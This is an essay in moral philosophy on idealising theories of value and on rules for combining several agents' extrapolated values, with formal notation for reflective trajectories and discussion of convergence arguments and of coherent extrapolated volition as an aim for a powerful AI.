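# From one agent's idealised values to many: aggregating extrapolated values without losing their content

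## Morality as the end point of one agent's reflection

In moral philosophy, idealising theories of value hold that what is good or right depends on what people would value after better reflection, not simply on what they value now. Better reflection usually means having more information, more argument and better self-knowledge. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for a single person. A group poses a further problem, because several people who each reflect ideally may end up with different values. Somebody then has to choose an aggregation rule, a function that turns the values of many agents into one ranking, choice or allocation. Proposals include acting only on what everyone's idealised values share, adding the values up, bargaining over them, and having everyone reflect together. All of these build on the theory for one agent.

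The most general form of that theory is called idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to an agent, if and only if, and because, the agent would hold certain evaluative attitudes towards it after going through an idealisation procedure. Evaluative attitudes include wants, endorsements and commitments, and the idealisation procedure is whatever improvement the theorist specifies. The word "because" separates this view from moral realism, which holds that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist can agree that a fully informed person would value kindness, on the ground that full information includes the fact that kindness is good. For the realist, reflection detects value that already exists. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, draws the same distinction between responses that are evidence of what is right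 and responses that constitute it, and idealising subjectivists hold that they constitute it.

One reason not to stop at what people actually want is that their wants can depend on false beliefs. Suppose a man dotes on his puppy and walks it in the park every day to make it happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no experiences. He would lose interest in the walks if he knew. This is an easy case because he already has a clear aim, a happy animal, and is wrong only about how to achieve it.

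Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She will pay a little for each swap to a ticket she prefers, so three swaps leave her with her original ticket and less money. She may know every fact about the three cities, but her preferences still don't settle where she should go. If there is an answer, it has to come from how she would revise those preferences on reflection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site, describes someone with circular preferences over pizza toppings and notes that behavioural economists have produced this pattern in numerous experiments. One way to help such a person is to work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. The entry warns that the answer might vary wildly with how one explains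 the problem to them.

### Who does the reflecting

Four well-known theories fit this outline, and they differ over whose improved thinking counts. The ideal observer is a hypothetical being rather than any particular person. *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (Firth, 1951) proposes that to apply an ethical word to something is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Such an observer knows every non-ethical fact and perceives all of them vividly, and Firth conceded that any plausible description of it would be "a partial description of God". An ideal adviser is an improved version of the person whose good is in question. Peter Railton (1986) identified a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning; David Lewis and Michael Smith defended related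 views. John Rawls's reflective equilibrium is a process in which someone adjusts her moral judgments and her principles to each other until they agree, and it requires no perfected person. Extrapolated volition is a prediction about a particular mind. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what a person would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be.

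Railton's roundabout phrase, "want himself to want", avoids a problem that Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 illustrate in an essay on the forum LessWrong. If someone wants to see a film, it is good for her to look up the showing times. Her fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, so if her good were whatever that self desired, looking them up would do her no good. But her fully informed self would still advise her actual self to look them up.

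Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. The narrow version matches principles to a person's initial judgments and smooths out irregularities. The wide version exposes those judgments to a broad range of principles, arguments and background theories, and leaves everything open to revision. Rawls allowed that it might radically change someone's sense of justice. He offered reflective equilibrium as a method for justifying moral views. It becomes an idealising theory of value only if one adds that judgments are true because they would be reached in equilibrium.

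Yudkowsky's version starts from a more everyday case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, guessing that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is for box B, even though he decided on box A. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists three ways to extend this move: more knowledge of facts, more arguments considered, and more reflectivity, which means self-knowledge and some degree of self-control. Yudkowsky was asking the practical question of what a very powerful AI should aim at, while the Arbital entry treats the one-person version as an account of what "right" means.

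The LessWrong essay also draws a distinction that applies to all four views, and I think a defence of any of them should address it. An idealised agent has certain features, such as omniscience, however it came by them, while an extrapolated agent is the result of a process that starts from the original person.

 That process is the part that a notation can capture.

### Reflection as a sequence of steps

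Let v stand for an agent's evaluative state: her wants, intuitions, principles and wishes about her own wishes, together with the beliefs that bear on them. Let R stand for one step of the idealisation procedure, such as learning a relevant fact, hearing an argument or discovering a motive she had hidden from herself. R takes one evaluative state and returns another. Applying it again and again gives the reflective trajectory

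v, R(v), R(R(v)), R(R(R(v))), …

Rⁿ(v) is the state after n steps. Defining a limit for the trajectory requires some measure of distance between evaluative states. The trajectory has a limit, v\*, if for every distance ε > 0, however small, there is a step N after which every Rⁿ(v) lies within ε of v\*. The agent's extrapolated values are the values in v\*, or in some earlier state if the theorist chooses to stop there.

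If R is continuous, so that nearly identical states have nearly identical successors, any limit v\* is also a fixed point, meaning that R(v\*) = v\*. As n grows, Rⁿ(v) approaches v\*, so R(Rⁿ(v)) approaches R(v\*). But R(Rⁿ(v)) is Rⁿ⁺¹(v), which also approaches v\*, so R(v\*) and v\* must be equal. Further reflection of the same kind would therefore leave the agent's state unchanged.

However, this sort of stability is easy to achieve. A dogmatist who ignores every argument is at a fixed point from the start, and a cult can produce members who sincerely approve of how it formed them. So the authority of v\* has to come from the quality of R, and R is hard to specify. We can't define a good step as one that brings the agent closer to the right answer, because the right answer is supposed to be whatever the steps produce. Arbital allows only arguments that do not "hack" the brain, as certain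 patterns of rotating pixels might, and uses standards the agent would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change the agent's mind. Suppose that a year in a monastery makes nearly every visitor devout without anyone saying anything false. Visitors asked whether R includes that year will probably answer differently before and after it.

Wishes about wishes raise a similar difficulty. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has decided to murder Steve and believes he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky reasons that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so he leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Few readers will object to this verdict, but it gives Fred's wish to be free of hatred priority over the hatred, and Fred really has both. Arbital acknowledges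 that it is an open question which parts of the self should control the others, and anyone who writes down R has already answered part of that question.

### How the limit can fail

Some trajectories have no limit because they cycle. If argument moves an agent from state a to state b, and the considerations salient in b move her back to a, then R(a) = b and R(b) = a, and she alternates for ever. Yudkowsky uses the term "muddle" for a related problem, self-contradiction within a volition. His example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

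Other trajectories drift. Knight describes how arguments about a principle generate variants of it, which attract new arguments and so generate further variants. Rawls himself doubted that anyone could ever consider all of them. An agent may never settle down even if her revisions keep getting smaller. Suppose that the weight she gives to equality over liberty lies between 0 and 1 and moves by 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, reversing direction whenever it hits either end. The steps shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without bound, so the weight keeps crossing the whole range forever, more and more slowly. An observer who watched her for a short while late in the process would think she had made up her mind.

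There may also be several possible limits. If R is fully specified and involves no chance, a given starting state has one trajectory and therefore at most one limit. Several limits can appear when the specification leaves something open, such as the order in which the agent reads two books, or when the steps involve chance. Yudkowsky calls the resulting unpredictability "spread". Whether small differences of this kind grow or die out depends on the dynamics of R. The starting moment also matters. The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that a person's evaluative perspective changes over her life, so she has a series of ideal advisers, one for each moment, who may contradict each other. If he is right, even a single person's values pose an aggregation problem. crazy88 and Muehlhauser find a problem with each of the obvious replies: privileging one moment looks ad hoc, assuming that all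 the advisers agree needs a defence, and combining their advice requires a rule for trading one off against another.

Sobel also questioned whether one agent could take in everything that full information requires. Some lives may be impossible to judge without living them, and living one life may spoil one's judgment of another. In the model of the ideal adviser he finds most plausible, she lives each life in turn, forgets each one before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But if she suddenly remembers a life from a very different outlook, the memory may be a poor guide to what that life was like, and the procedure might drive her mad. In the notation, he doubts whether any R can add experience without distorting what is already there.

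Finally, a trajectory can have a limit that the starting agent finds alien. Yudkowsky measures this by "distance", roughly how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present self. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it; at medium distance, agreement would take extended education and argument; at long distance, the present self finds the result incomprehensible. In Sobel's version, an adviser used to perfect knowledge might see her limited original self as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the original would be better off dead. Ben-Moshe makes a related objection to Firth's observer, which is so far removed from human sensibilities that it is unclear why its decisions should bind or move anyone. An alien limit is a different kind of failure from a missing one, since the theory does return an answer but the agent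 may see no reason to accept it.

### What "right" refers to, and for whom

Where the limit exists, the theory uses it to fix what a moral word like "right" refers to. According to Arbital, for each person at a single moment, "right" names a logical constant, which is the result of running the extrapolation on that person as they are. A logical constant is settled whether or not anyone knows it, like the trillionth digit of π. So a person can use the word correctly while being uncertain or mistaken about what is right, and can learn more about it.

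The entry compares this view of morality with counting apples. The number of apples on a table is the output of a function, counting, applied to the table, not a tag attached to the apples. People can miscount, and if a pill made everyone see seven apples where there are six, there would still be six. Similarly, suppose a pill would make someone want to kill, changing her state from v to w. On this view, when she uses the word "right" before taking the pill, it refers to the limit of the trajectory from v, even if she is imagining having taken it. She can therefore say truly that killing would still be wrong, and that her later self would merely want something other than what is right.

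crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out that an account of what value is must give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a technique for estimating someone's values can be useful even if it is imperfect. If an agent's reflection cycles or has more than one possible end point, that may be a nuisance for the technique, but it leaves a definition of "right" as the end point of reflection with no referent, or with more than one.

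The constant also belongs to one speaker. If v₁\* is Ann's limit and v₂\* is Ben's, then Ann is speaking about v₁\* when she calls a policy right, and Ben is speaking about v₂\*. They are talking about the same thing if the limits coincide, but the definition does not settle whether they would. Arbital accepts the consequence in the extreme case of a machine that cares only about making paperclips. On this view, the machine has made no error of reasoning and does not disagree with us about what is right, because it is not pursuing what is right at all.

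Firth's theory has no such index, so "any ideal observer" means the same thing whoever says it. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that theories built like his can therefore explain how people and communities genuinely disagree. Idealising subjectivists give this up to tie what is valuable for a person to that person's own mind. This creates a problem for groups, because Ann and Ben together have two limits, v₁\* and v₂\*, and the definition doesn't specify what "right" means for the pair.

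### Values as numbers

Most proposals for combining limits need each limit to be represented by a utility function, which assigns a number u(x) to each outcome x such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern guarantees that such a function exists if the agent's extrapolated values rank all outcomes, without gaps or circles, and also rank gambles over outcomes in a suitably consistent way. The woman with the circular holiday preferences has no utility function, because three numbers in a circle cannot each be larger than the next. An agent whose limit leaves some outcomes incomparable has none either.

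The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose that Ann assigns 10 to a museum visit, 6 to a day at the beach and 0 to a day at home. This means that she is indifferent between the beach for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the museum and a 40% chance of home. The numbers 120, 112 and 100 would mean the same thing, since 112 is 60% of the way from 100 to 120. In general, u and a·u + b describe the same agent, for any positive a and any b. Only ratios of differences are meaningful, because they are the same on every permissible scale. In Ann's case, the step from home to beach is always 0.6 of the step from home to museum.

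So if Ben gives the museum 20, we can't conclude that he cares about it twice as much as Ann does. crazy88 and Muehlhauser note that the same problem arises in comparing the numbers that one person would assign at different times.

### Three tests of what survives

Here, the content of an agent's values means which options the agent ranks, in what order, and how strong its preferences are relative to one another. An aggregation rule combines the content of many agents' values into one result, and there are three ways to check how much of that content survives.

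The simplest measure of how much content survives aggregation is the number of pairs of options that the group ranking still decides. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m options, so four options give six pairs. A rule that declares every pair a tie reverses no one's preferences, but it decides none of the pairs.

A group ranking can decide many pairs of options and still ignore the people concerned, so a further test is how well it correlates with each agent's own ranking. One standard measure, Kendall's rank correlation, takes the number of pairs on which two rankings agree, subtracts the number on which they disagree, and divides by the total number of pairs. Undecided pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement. The measure runs from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. If Ann ranks four options A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and Ben ranks them B, A, D, C, they agree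 on four pairs and disagree on two, so their correlation is 1/3.

| Group ranking | Pairs decided | Correlation with Ann | Correlation with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the comparisons that both make | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ann's own ranking | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D, C, B, A | 6 of 6 | −1 | −0.33 |

The bottom row decides every pair and fails both of them. Kendall's measure uses only the order of the options. To account for strength of preference, one can correlate the utilities themselves. The ordinary correlation coefficient stays the same when an agent's zero or unit changes, so one can measure how closely a group ranking tracks each agent without first settling how to compare their scales.

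The remaining test is whether any agent, at her own limit of reflection, would endorse the group ranking. Even a ranking that correlates highly with Ann's might fail this test, because it could match hers on nearly every pair and reverse the one comparison she regards as beyond compromise. A compromise can also be a position that nobody holds. An Arbital example has two physicists who put the mass of the electron at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Both would be unhappy with a machine that adopted 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, though both might accept one that settled the matter by a method of inquiry they share. Endorsement also depends on the alternative. Ann may accept a ranking if refusing it means open conflict with Ben, but reject the same ranking if refusing it means they each go their own way.

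## Would different agents reach the same end point?

If Ann and Ben reached the same limit of reflection, nobody would have to choose an aggregation rule for them. The shared ranking would correlate perfectly with each of their own rankings, and both would endorse it. In the notation above, the convergence claim is that vᵢ\* = vⱼ\* for any two agents i and j who go through the idealisation procedure. "Any two agents" might mean any two people now alive or any two possible beings that can reason, and the claim is much harder to defend in the second sense.

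Any two agents who reach an end point would reach the same one if each step of reflection under R shrank the distance between any two evaluative states to at most a fixed fraction c of what it was, with c below 1. Agents who start a distance d apart would then be at most cⁿd apart after n steps, and this bound approaches zero however they grew up. With c = 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the gap more than 37,000-fold. But a single pair of people who had finished reflecting and still disagreed would refute the condition, because further steps would leave the distance between them unchanged.

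### Two arguments for convergence

Firth's ideal observers, whose shared approval makes an act right, are fully informed, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth drew this list from what people already look for in a moral judge. People distrust the verdict of someone who is ignorant or angry, or who has a stake in the outcome, and each item on the list removes one such source of error. To conclude that all ideal observers would agree, Firth also needs the premise that nothing else could make two of them disagree.

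Richard Brandt challenged that premise in 1955, though Kawall notes that he embraced the ideal observer theory in his early work. A normal person's reactions depend partly on upbringing, so two observers might have every feature on the list and still react differently. Brandt had done fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona. Hopi children tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief, such as that birds feel no pain, that would explain why the Hopi reacted differently from him, but he found none.

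Firth's definition isn't relative to the observer even if Brandt is right. When ideal observers disagree about an act, they would neither all approve of it nor all disapprove of it, so by the definition the act is neither right nor wrong. The definition therefore can't settle any dispute that remains after ideal reflection.

Michael Smith tried to give a reason for expecting agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, sets the argument out again before criticising it. It goes roughly as follows:

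1. What justifies an action is that it brings about something intrinsically desirable, meaning worth wanting for its own sake.
2. Something is intrinsically desirable if people would want it once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism.
3. Immunity requires, among other things, knowing how to achieve one's ends and having general, coherent and unified desires.
4. People could meet all these requirements and still want different things, which would make their desires arbitrary. So immunity also requires that everyone who meets the requirements would want the same things.
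5. Everyone who meets them would in fact want the same things.

The first four premises describe what Smith thought ordinary moral thinking commits people to. They imply that something is desirable only when combined with the fifth. If the fifth premise is false, nothing is desirable for anyone, rather than different things being desirable for different people.

Smith also needed convergence among all possible agents who meet the requirements. Suppose everyone who actually exists wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but only by accident. If their agreement were enough to settle the moral facts, those facts would be different in a world where everyone wanted something else.

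He supported the fifth premise by claiming that argument changes people's beliefs about what is worth wanting, and that a coherent person's desires follow those beliefs. He expected both the beliefs and the desires to converge as arguments improved and reasoners became more sensitive to them. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* reports that he also took the tendency of past moral debates to end in agreement as inductive evidence that rational and informed people would agree.

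### Tastes, ideals and slices of cake

*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) begins by distinguishing two kinds of convergence. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome, but not the same thing for ourselves. If each of us wants the larger slice for himself, our desires have the same "de se" content, meaning that we would each describe our desire the same way in the first person. Smith's convergence was of this second kind. Perfect egoists would satisfy it, since each wants "my own pleasure", but they would still fight over the cake. So even complete de se convergence would not remove the need for aggregation. Agents would also have to rank outcomes in the same order.

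Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines a related tension in Smith's view. Smith held that ideal desires are the same for every agent, but also accepted that some reasons depend on an agent's own position, such as a parent's reasons to care for her own child.

Tastes seem to be a counterexample to convergence, since no amount of reflection will make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answered by treating a taste as part of a person's circumstances. He preferred beer to wine, but he could agree that if he preferred wine, a bar with good wine would give him a reason to go there. Sobel thinks this may well deal with tastes, but it doesn't deal with what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he wants to be cruel.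 For Smith's agents to converge, they would have to agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes, and on all their ideals. Some ideals are purely personal. Someone may want to dress fashionably even if she stops caring about fashion, without thinking that people who don't share this ideal are immoral or irrational.

Sobel also disputes the historical evidence. Moral argument has often produced agreement between people who already shared a vocabulary and an education, relied on religious authority, or were in a poor position to object. Smith needed a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic, and Sobel finds no such series in Smith's book.

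If reasons require convergence, as the fourth premise says, and people don't converge, then nobody has a reason to avoid pain or to choose the ice cream they like. Sobel finds this conclusion hard to take seriously, and Smith has since given up part of the premise. He now says he was wrong to require that non-moral reasons be non-arbitrary, because people's arbitrary desires allow them to choose how to live.

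### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people who know all the facts and make no mistakes in reasoning but have very strange values. Derek Parfit imagined one such person, a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way except when they will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Another is Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. Most philosophers treat such cases as objections to any theory on which reasons depend on the agent's own attitudes. Street accepts that Caligula would have reason to torture people, but she thinks this conclusion seems less incredible once we work out in detail what he would be like.

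*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, describes one way she fills in Parfit's case. At midnight on Monday the man's preferences change, and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an operation for Tuesday. His earlier selves have in effect been working against his Tuesday self. That is an odd way to live, but his preferences are consistent at every moment. Coherence and information restrict how an agent's values fit together, but a bizarre set of values can fit together perfectly well. If Caligula is possible, some other part of R would have to change his values.

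Gilbert Harman described a case of this sort, a successful criminal whose desires give him no reason to stop, however well he reasons. Smith originally replied that someone who holds out against nearly everyone else's judgment is intellectually arrogant, and so isn't fully rational. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate, because a criminal could listen to every argument with proper humility and still want the same things.

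Smith now goes further and admits that he never managed to say what arrogance is without presupposing which desires ideal reasoners would share. The underlying problem, which he credits to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, is that reflective equilibrium yields credible conclusions only from credible starting points. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist Thomas Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them that satisfy him, and settles into a stable position. We could say which of them reasoned from bad premises only if we knew what is desirable, which is what convergence was supposed to establish. Smith calls his 1994 argument a failure. In the notation, the two philosophers' positions are different fixed points of the same R, so R doesn't take all states to the same end point.

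### A narrower convergence

Smith's replacement argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is one that succeeds in getting its nourishment at its host's expense. Agents have the capacities to learn about the world and to satisfy their desires in it. On Smith's account, an ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if its situation were somewhat different. It could fail if its present desires led it to frustrate its later ones, or if other agents got in its way. So Smith gives the ideal agent two strong desires, that everyone should have these capacities and that it should not interfere with anyone's use of them. He also places it among other ideal agents. Because these desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, every possible ideal agent has them. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith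 (2025) derives from agency two principles that people must weigh against each other. One is similar to a consequentialist principle, which concerns good outcomes, and the other is similar to a deontological principle, which concerns duties and limits on how we may act.

If this works, Caligula is not an ideal agent, since he has no desire to leave others alone. But Sobel pointed out in 1999 that anyone can guarantee convergence by counting people as proper deliberators only if they reach approved conclusions. Smith can reply that he hasn't picked the two desires for their moral appeal. He compares accounts of ideal agency by how simple they are and how robustly agents succeed under each, and he thinks his account is better. However, Caligula could accept this comparison and still ask why making other people's success less robust is a defect in his desires. I think any answer the argument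 gives him already assumes he should care.

The shared content is also thin. Smith sums it up as reasons to help others, to avoid interfering with them, and otherwise to do whatever one wants. He admits that the weights of these reasons are extremely vague and expects people to need agreed social rules to make them more definite. Even in his ideal world, people live in very different ways, so an aggregation rule would still have to deal with most of what they care about.

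### Letting "right" refer to different things

An idealising theory doesn't require convergence if moral words can refer to different end points for different people. Arbital, for example, ties "right" to the speaker. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. "We" could include all of humanity, or only the speaker and people like her in the relevant way. Lewis concedes that values of this kind may deserve the name only loosely speaking.

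Suppose Ann says that eating meat is wrong and Ben says that it isn't. If they belong to the same "we", one of them is mistaken, and more reflection might show which. If they don't, both may be speaking truly, and they aren't contradicting each other, just as two people aren't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". They can't tell in advance which case applies, because that depends on where their reflection would end. Firth's theory avoids this problem, but it gives no verdict where ideal observers disagree.

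Smith used the same point in 1994 to argue that reasons require convergence. If reasons are relative to each person, he said, two people who dispute whether there is a reason to do something may be talking about different things. Sobel replies that they can still argue about one person's reasons. Whether Ann has a reason to stop eating meat depends on what Ann would want after proper deliberation, and Ben can be right or wrong about that. But Sobel grants that this probably doesn't establish reasons that apply to every rational being as such, which is what many people take moral reasons to be.

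Ann and Ben also have a practical conflict that no account of meaning will resolve. If she wants their canteen to stop serving meat and he doesn't, they still have to settle what it will serve.

### A scale from agreement to none

Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) sets out possibilities ranging from a universe in which most intelligent beings end up with similar values to one in which there are no normative facts.

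| | What there are facts about | What happens on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What everyone should value | Most intelligent beings discover the facts and end up with similar preferences |
| 2 | What everyone should value | The facts motivate only part of each mind, so beings share some values and keep others of their own |
| 3 | How to turn drives, emotions and intuitions into preferences, but not what everyone should value | Each agent has values that are correct for that agent |
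| 4 | What is rational, but not how to arrive at one's preferences | Each person's reflection settles somewhere that depends on her psychology |
| 5 | The same as in 4 | A person's reflection may end in very different places depending on trivial differences at the start |
| 6 | Nothing normative, not even what is rational | No standard of rationality determines what counts as reflecting well |

On the third alternative, someone can reflect until her values are stable and still have reflected wrongly, ending up with the wrong values for her. On the fourth, she cannot make this mistake. Smith's 1994 view is even stronger than the first alternative, since he wanted agreement among all possible ideal agents. His current view is closer to the second, and Street's is close to the fourth.

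Under the first alternative, aggregation is hardly needed. Under the second, third and fourth, each agent has extrapolated values, which can conflict with those of other agents. Under the fifth, it isn't clear what to aggregate, because a person who isn't already fully rational has no single set of extrapolated values. Under the sixth, there are also no standards for specifying R.

### Agreeing on an answer instead

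*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a 2026 essay, takes a different approach to finding agreement. It draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's study of games in which people succeed by making the same choice without communicating. Suppose two friends have arranged to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't said where or when, and both know that the phone network is down. They will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, even if neither likes it, because each expects the other to expect that choice.

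The essay applies this to moral questions. A population's Schelling answer to a question is the one its members would give most often if each answered separately and everyone knew that they were all trying to give the most common answer. In the "cosmic" version, the population is all plausible intelligent civilisations. These civilisations share very little background, so they can coordinate only on answers supported by short, general reasons.

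One example is the question of whether stealing is good or bad, all else being equal. Any complex civilisation needs fairly stable expectations about who controls which resources, and stealing disrupts them. It is hard to describe a civilisation that thrives on the norm that stealing is good without making the case contrived or changing what "stealing" means. Respondents can notice this asymmetry and expect others to notice it too. That makes "bad" the obvious answer to coordinate on, and each respondent grows more confident in it as the others do.

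The Schelling answer can differ from the majority's own opinion. In one of the essay's examples, 10% of the population say "good" and 20% say "bad", both for simple reasons, while the other 70% say "good" for a reason that is very hard to grasp. Although 80% say "good", a respondent who understands only the simple reasons sees "bad" ahead by two to one and may wrongly guess that it is the majority's answer. The essay leaves open which answer would become the Schelling answer.

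The obvious objection is that an agent can know the Schelling answer and not care. Caligula could work out that most beings would say "torture is bad", say so himself, and carry on torturing. The essay grants this. It distinguishes between recognising, endorsing and following a norm, and claims only that beings would recognise it. It adds that most agents who want anything benefit from being predictable and from having more partners to cooperate with. That gives a trader a reason to respect the norm against stealing, but it gives little reason to someone powerful enough to do without partners.

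Moral realists face a similar problem. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if we know mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, that doesn't settle what to do. Idealising subjectivism avoids some of this difficulty because it is linked to the agent's own attitudes. Schelling goodness gives up that link to get agreement.

It also has very little content. "Lying is bad" and "healing is good" are both all-else-equal judgments, so together they don't settle whether a doctor should lie to a patient to get him to accept treatment. The essay expresses less confidence about questions that depend on human biology and history, such as whether it is bad to punish men for loving other men. A norm that did well on this measure would be easy for everyone to find, but it might be nobody's favourite.

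### How much the evidence can tell us

Professional philosophers have spent more time on moral argument than most people, and they remain divided. About 1,800 philosophers answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers. Roughly 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, though respondents could choose more than one. About 62% favoured moral realism and 26% anti-realism.

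People can disagree less about what to do than their split over theories suggests. About 63% of respondents favoured diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person rather than five, and 13% were against. Still, it's striking that no theory has the support of even half the respondents, since they have read many of the same arguments.

This is only weak evidence that their limits differ, though, because philosophers have taken only a few steps along very long trajectories. Parfit pointed out that non-religious ethics is a young subject. Agreement would be weak evidence too, which matters more in practice because optimists usually cite agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines in detail the optimistic case that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated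 to act on it. This is a stronger condition than convergence, since people could all converge on a mistake. A surprising number of the essay's early readers thought that, in good conditions, even a global dictator would reach such a view and act on it.

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may disappear once people have enough of them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences will both want to cure malaria. Given far more power to shape lives, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second would regard as nearly worthless.

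Social pressure also produces agreement. Under intense pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The worldwide drift towards liberal values might reflect similar pressure, the needs of industrial economies, or which countries won the major wars. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect the drift to continue in very different conditions.

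The essay also compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whichever way they went. But if their directions differ by one degree, they are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after a hundred miles. The comparison shows why present agreement proves little, but it doesn't show that reflection diverges. Walkers in a steep valley may all end up at the same river, and Smith originally argued, in effect, that moral reasoning converges in this way.

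Better reasoning would remove some disagreement. Forethought expects advanced AI to correct many factual and logical errors, and to let people reflect far more than anyone has so far. But people would start from different places and endorse different ways of reflecting, so they might end up far apart even without such errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that broad convergence on the right values is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct view may be too alien to motivate people, and if it is false, people who start from different places have little reason to end up with the same highly specific values. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with compromise.

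## Acting only where extrapolated values agree

People whose reflection leads them to different values may still want some of the same things. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the aim Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a very powerful AI, the AI would act on those things and leave the rest alone. CEV is unusual as an aggregation rule because it produces a partial list of things to bring about and things to prevent, rather than a ranking of all outcomes.

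### Whose wishes, and how settled they are

The input is each person's extrapolated wishes, including whatever influence people would have had on one another if they "had grown up farther together". Each wish is labelled with its spread (unpredictability), muddle (self-contradiction) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the present person).

A wish can have spread because the outcome depends on genuine randomness, because the AI lacks some fact about the person, or because the calculation is too long to carry out. A variant of the diamond case illustrates muddle: Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Distance is zero for what Fred actually decides, and it also grows when the extrapolation relies on less certain steps. Yudkowsky called all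 three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Someone also has to decide whose wishes count. Arbital proposes counting every living human equally. Animals and the dead get no direct say, but if nearly everyone alive would on reflection want to protect animals, the AI would protect them. The reasons are partly political. Living people can object to a project that ignores them, and "everyone alive" is a simple line that rival parties might all accept. A reader's comment under the entry disputes that they would. Someone rich might propose weights that follow present influence, and someone with many children might want future generations to count. Equal weights would also take influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to obstruct the project. The commenter suggests that if the purpose is to avoid a fight, it would be more natural to give each party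 enough influence that it has no reason to start one.

### From wishes to action

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. He gives no formula, but a simple one has the properties he describes. Each person's wish gets a weight that rises with its strength, clarity and predictability. If S is the total weight of the wishes for an action and O is the total weight of the wishes against it, then coherence is S − kO, and the AI acts if this exceeds some threshold. Here k is greater than 1, because Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

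Suppose 60 of 100 people mildly favour a plan but are muddled about it, so each has a weight of 1. Another 10 oppose it strongly and clearly, with a weight of 4 each, and the other 30 don't care. Support is 60 and opposition is 40. The score is +20 if k is 1 and −20 if k is 2. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60% might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, but here the result depends on k, which he doesn't specify.

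The AI also needs much more agreement to steer the world into a narrow range of futures than to rule one out. Distance, muddle and spread weaken a "yes" to an outcome faster than a "no". Yudkowsky imagines predicting with 80% confidence that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

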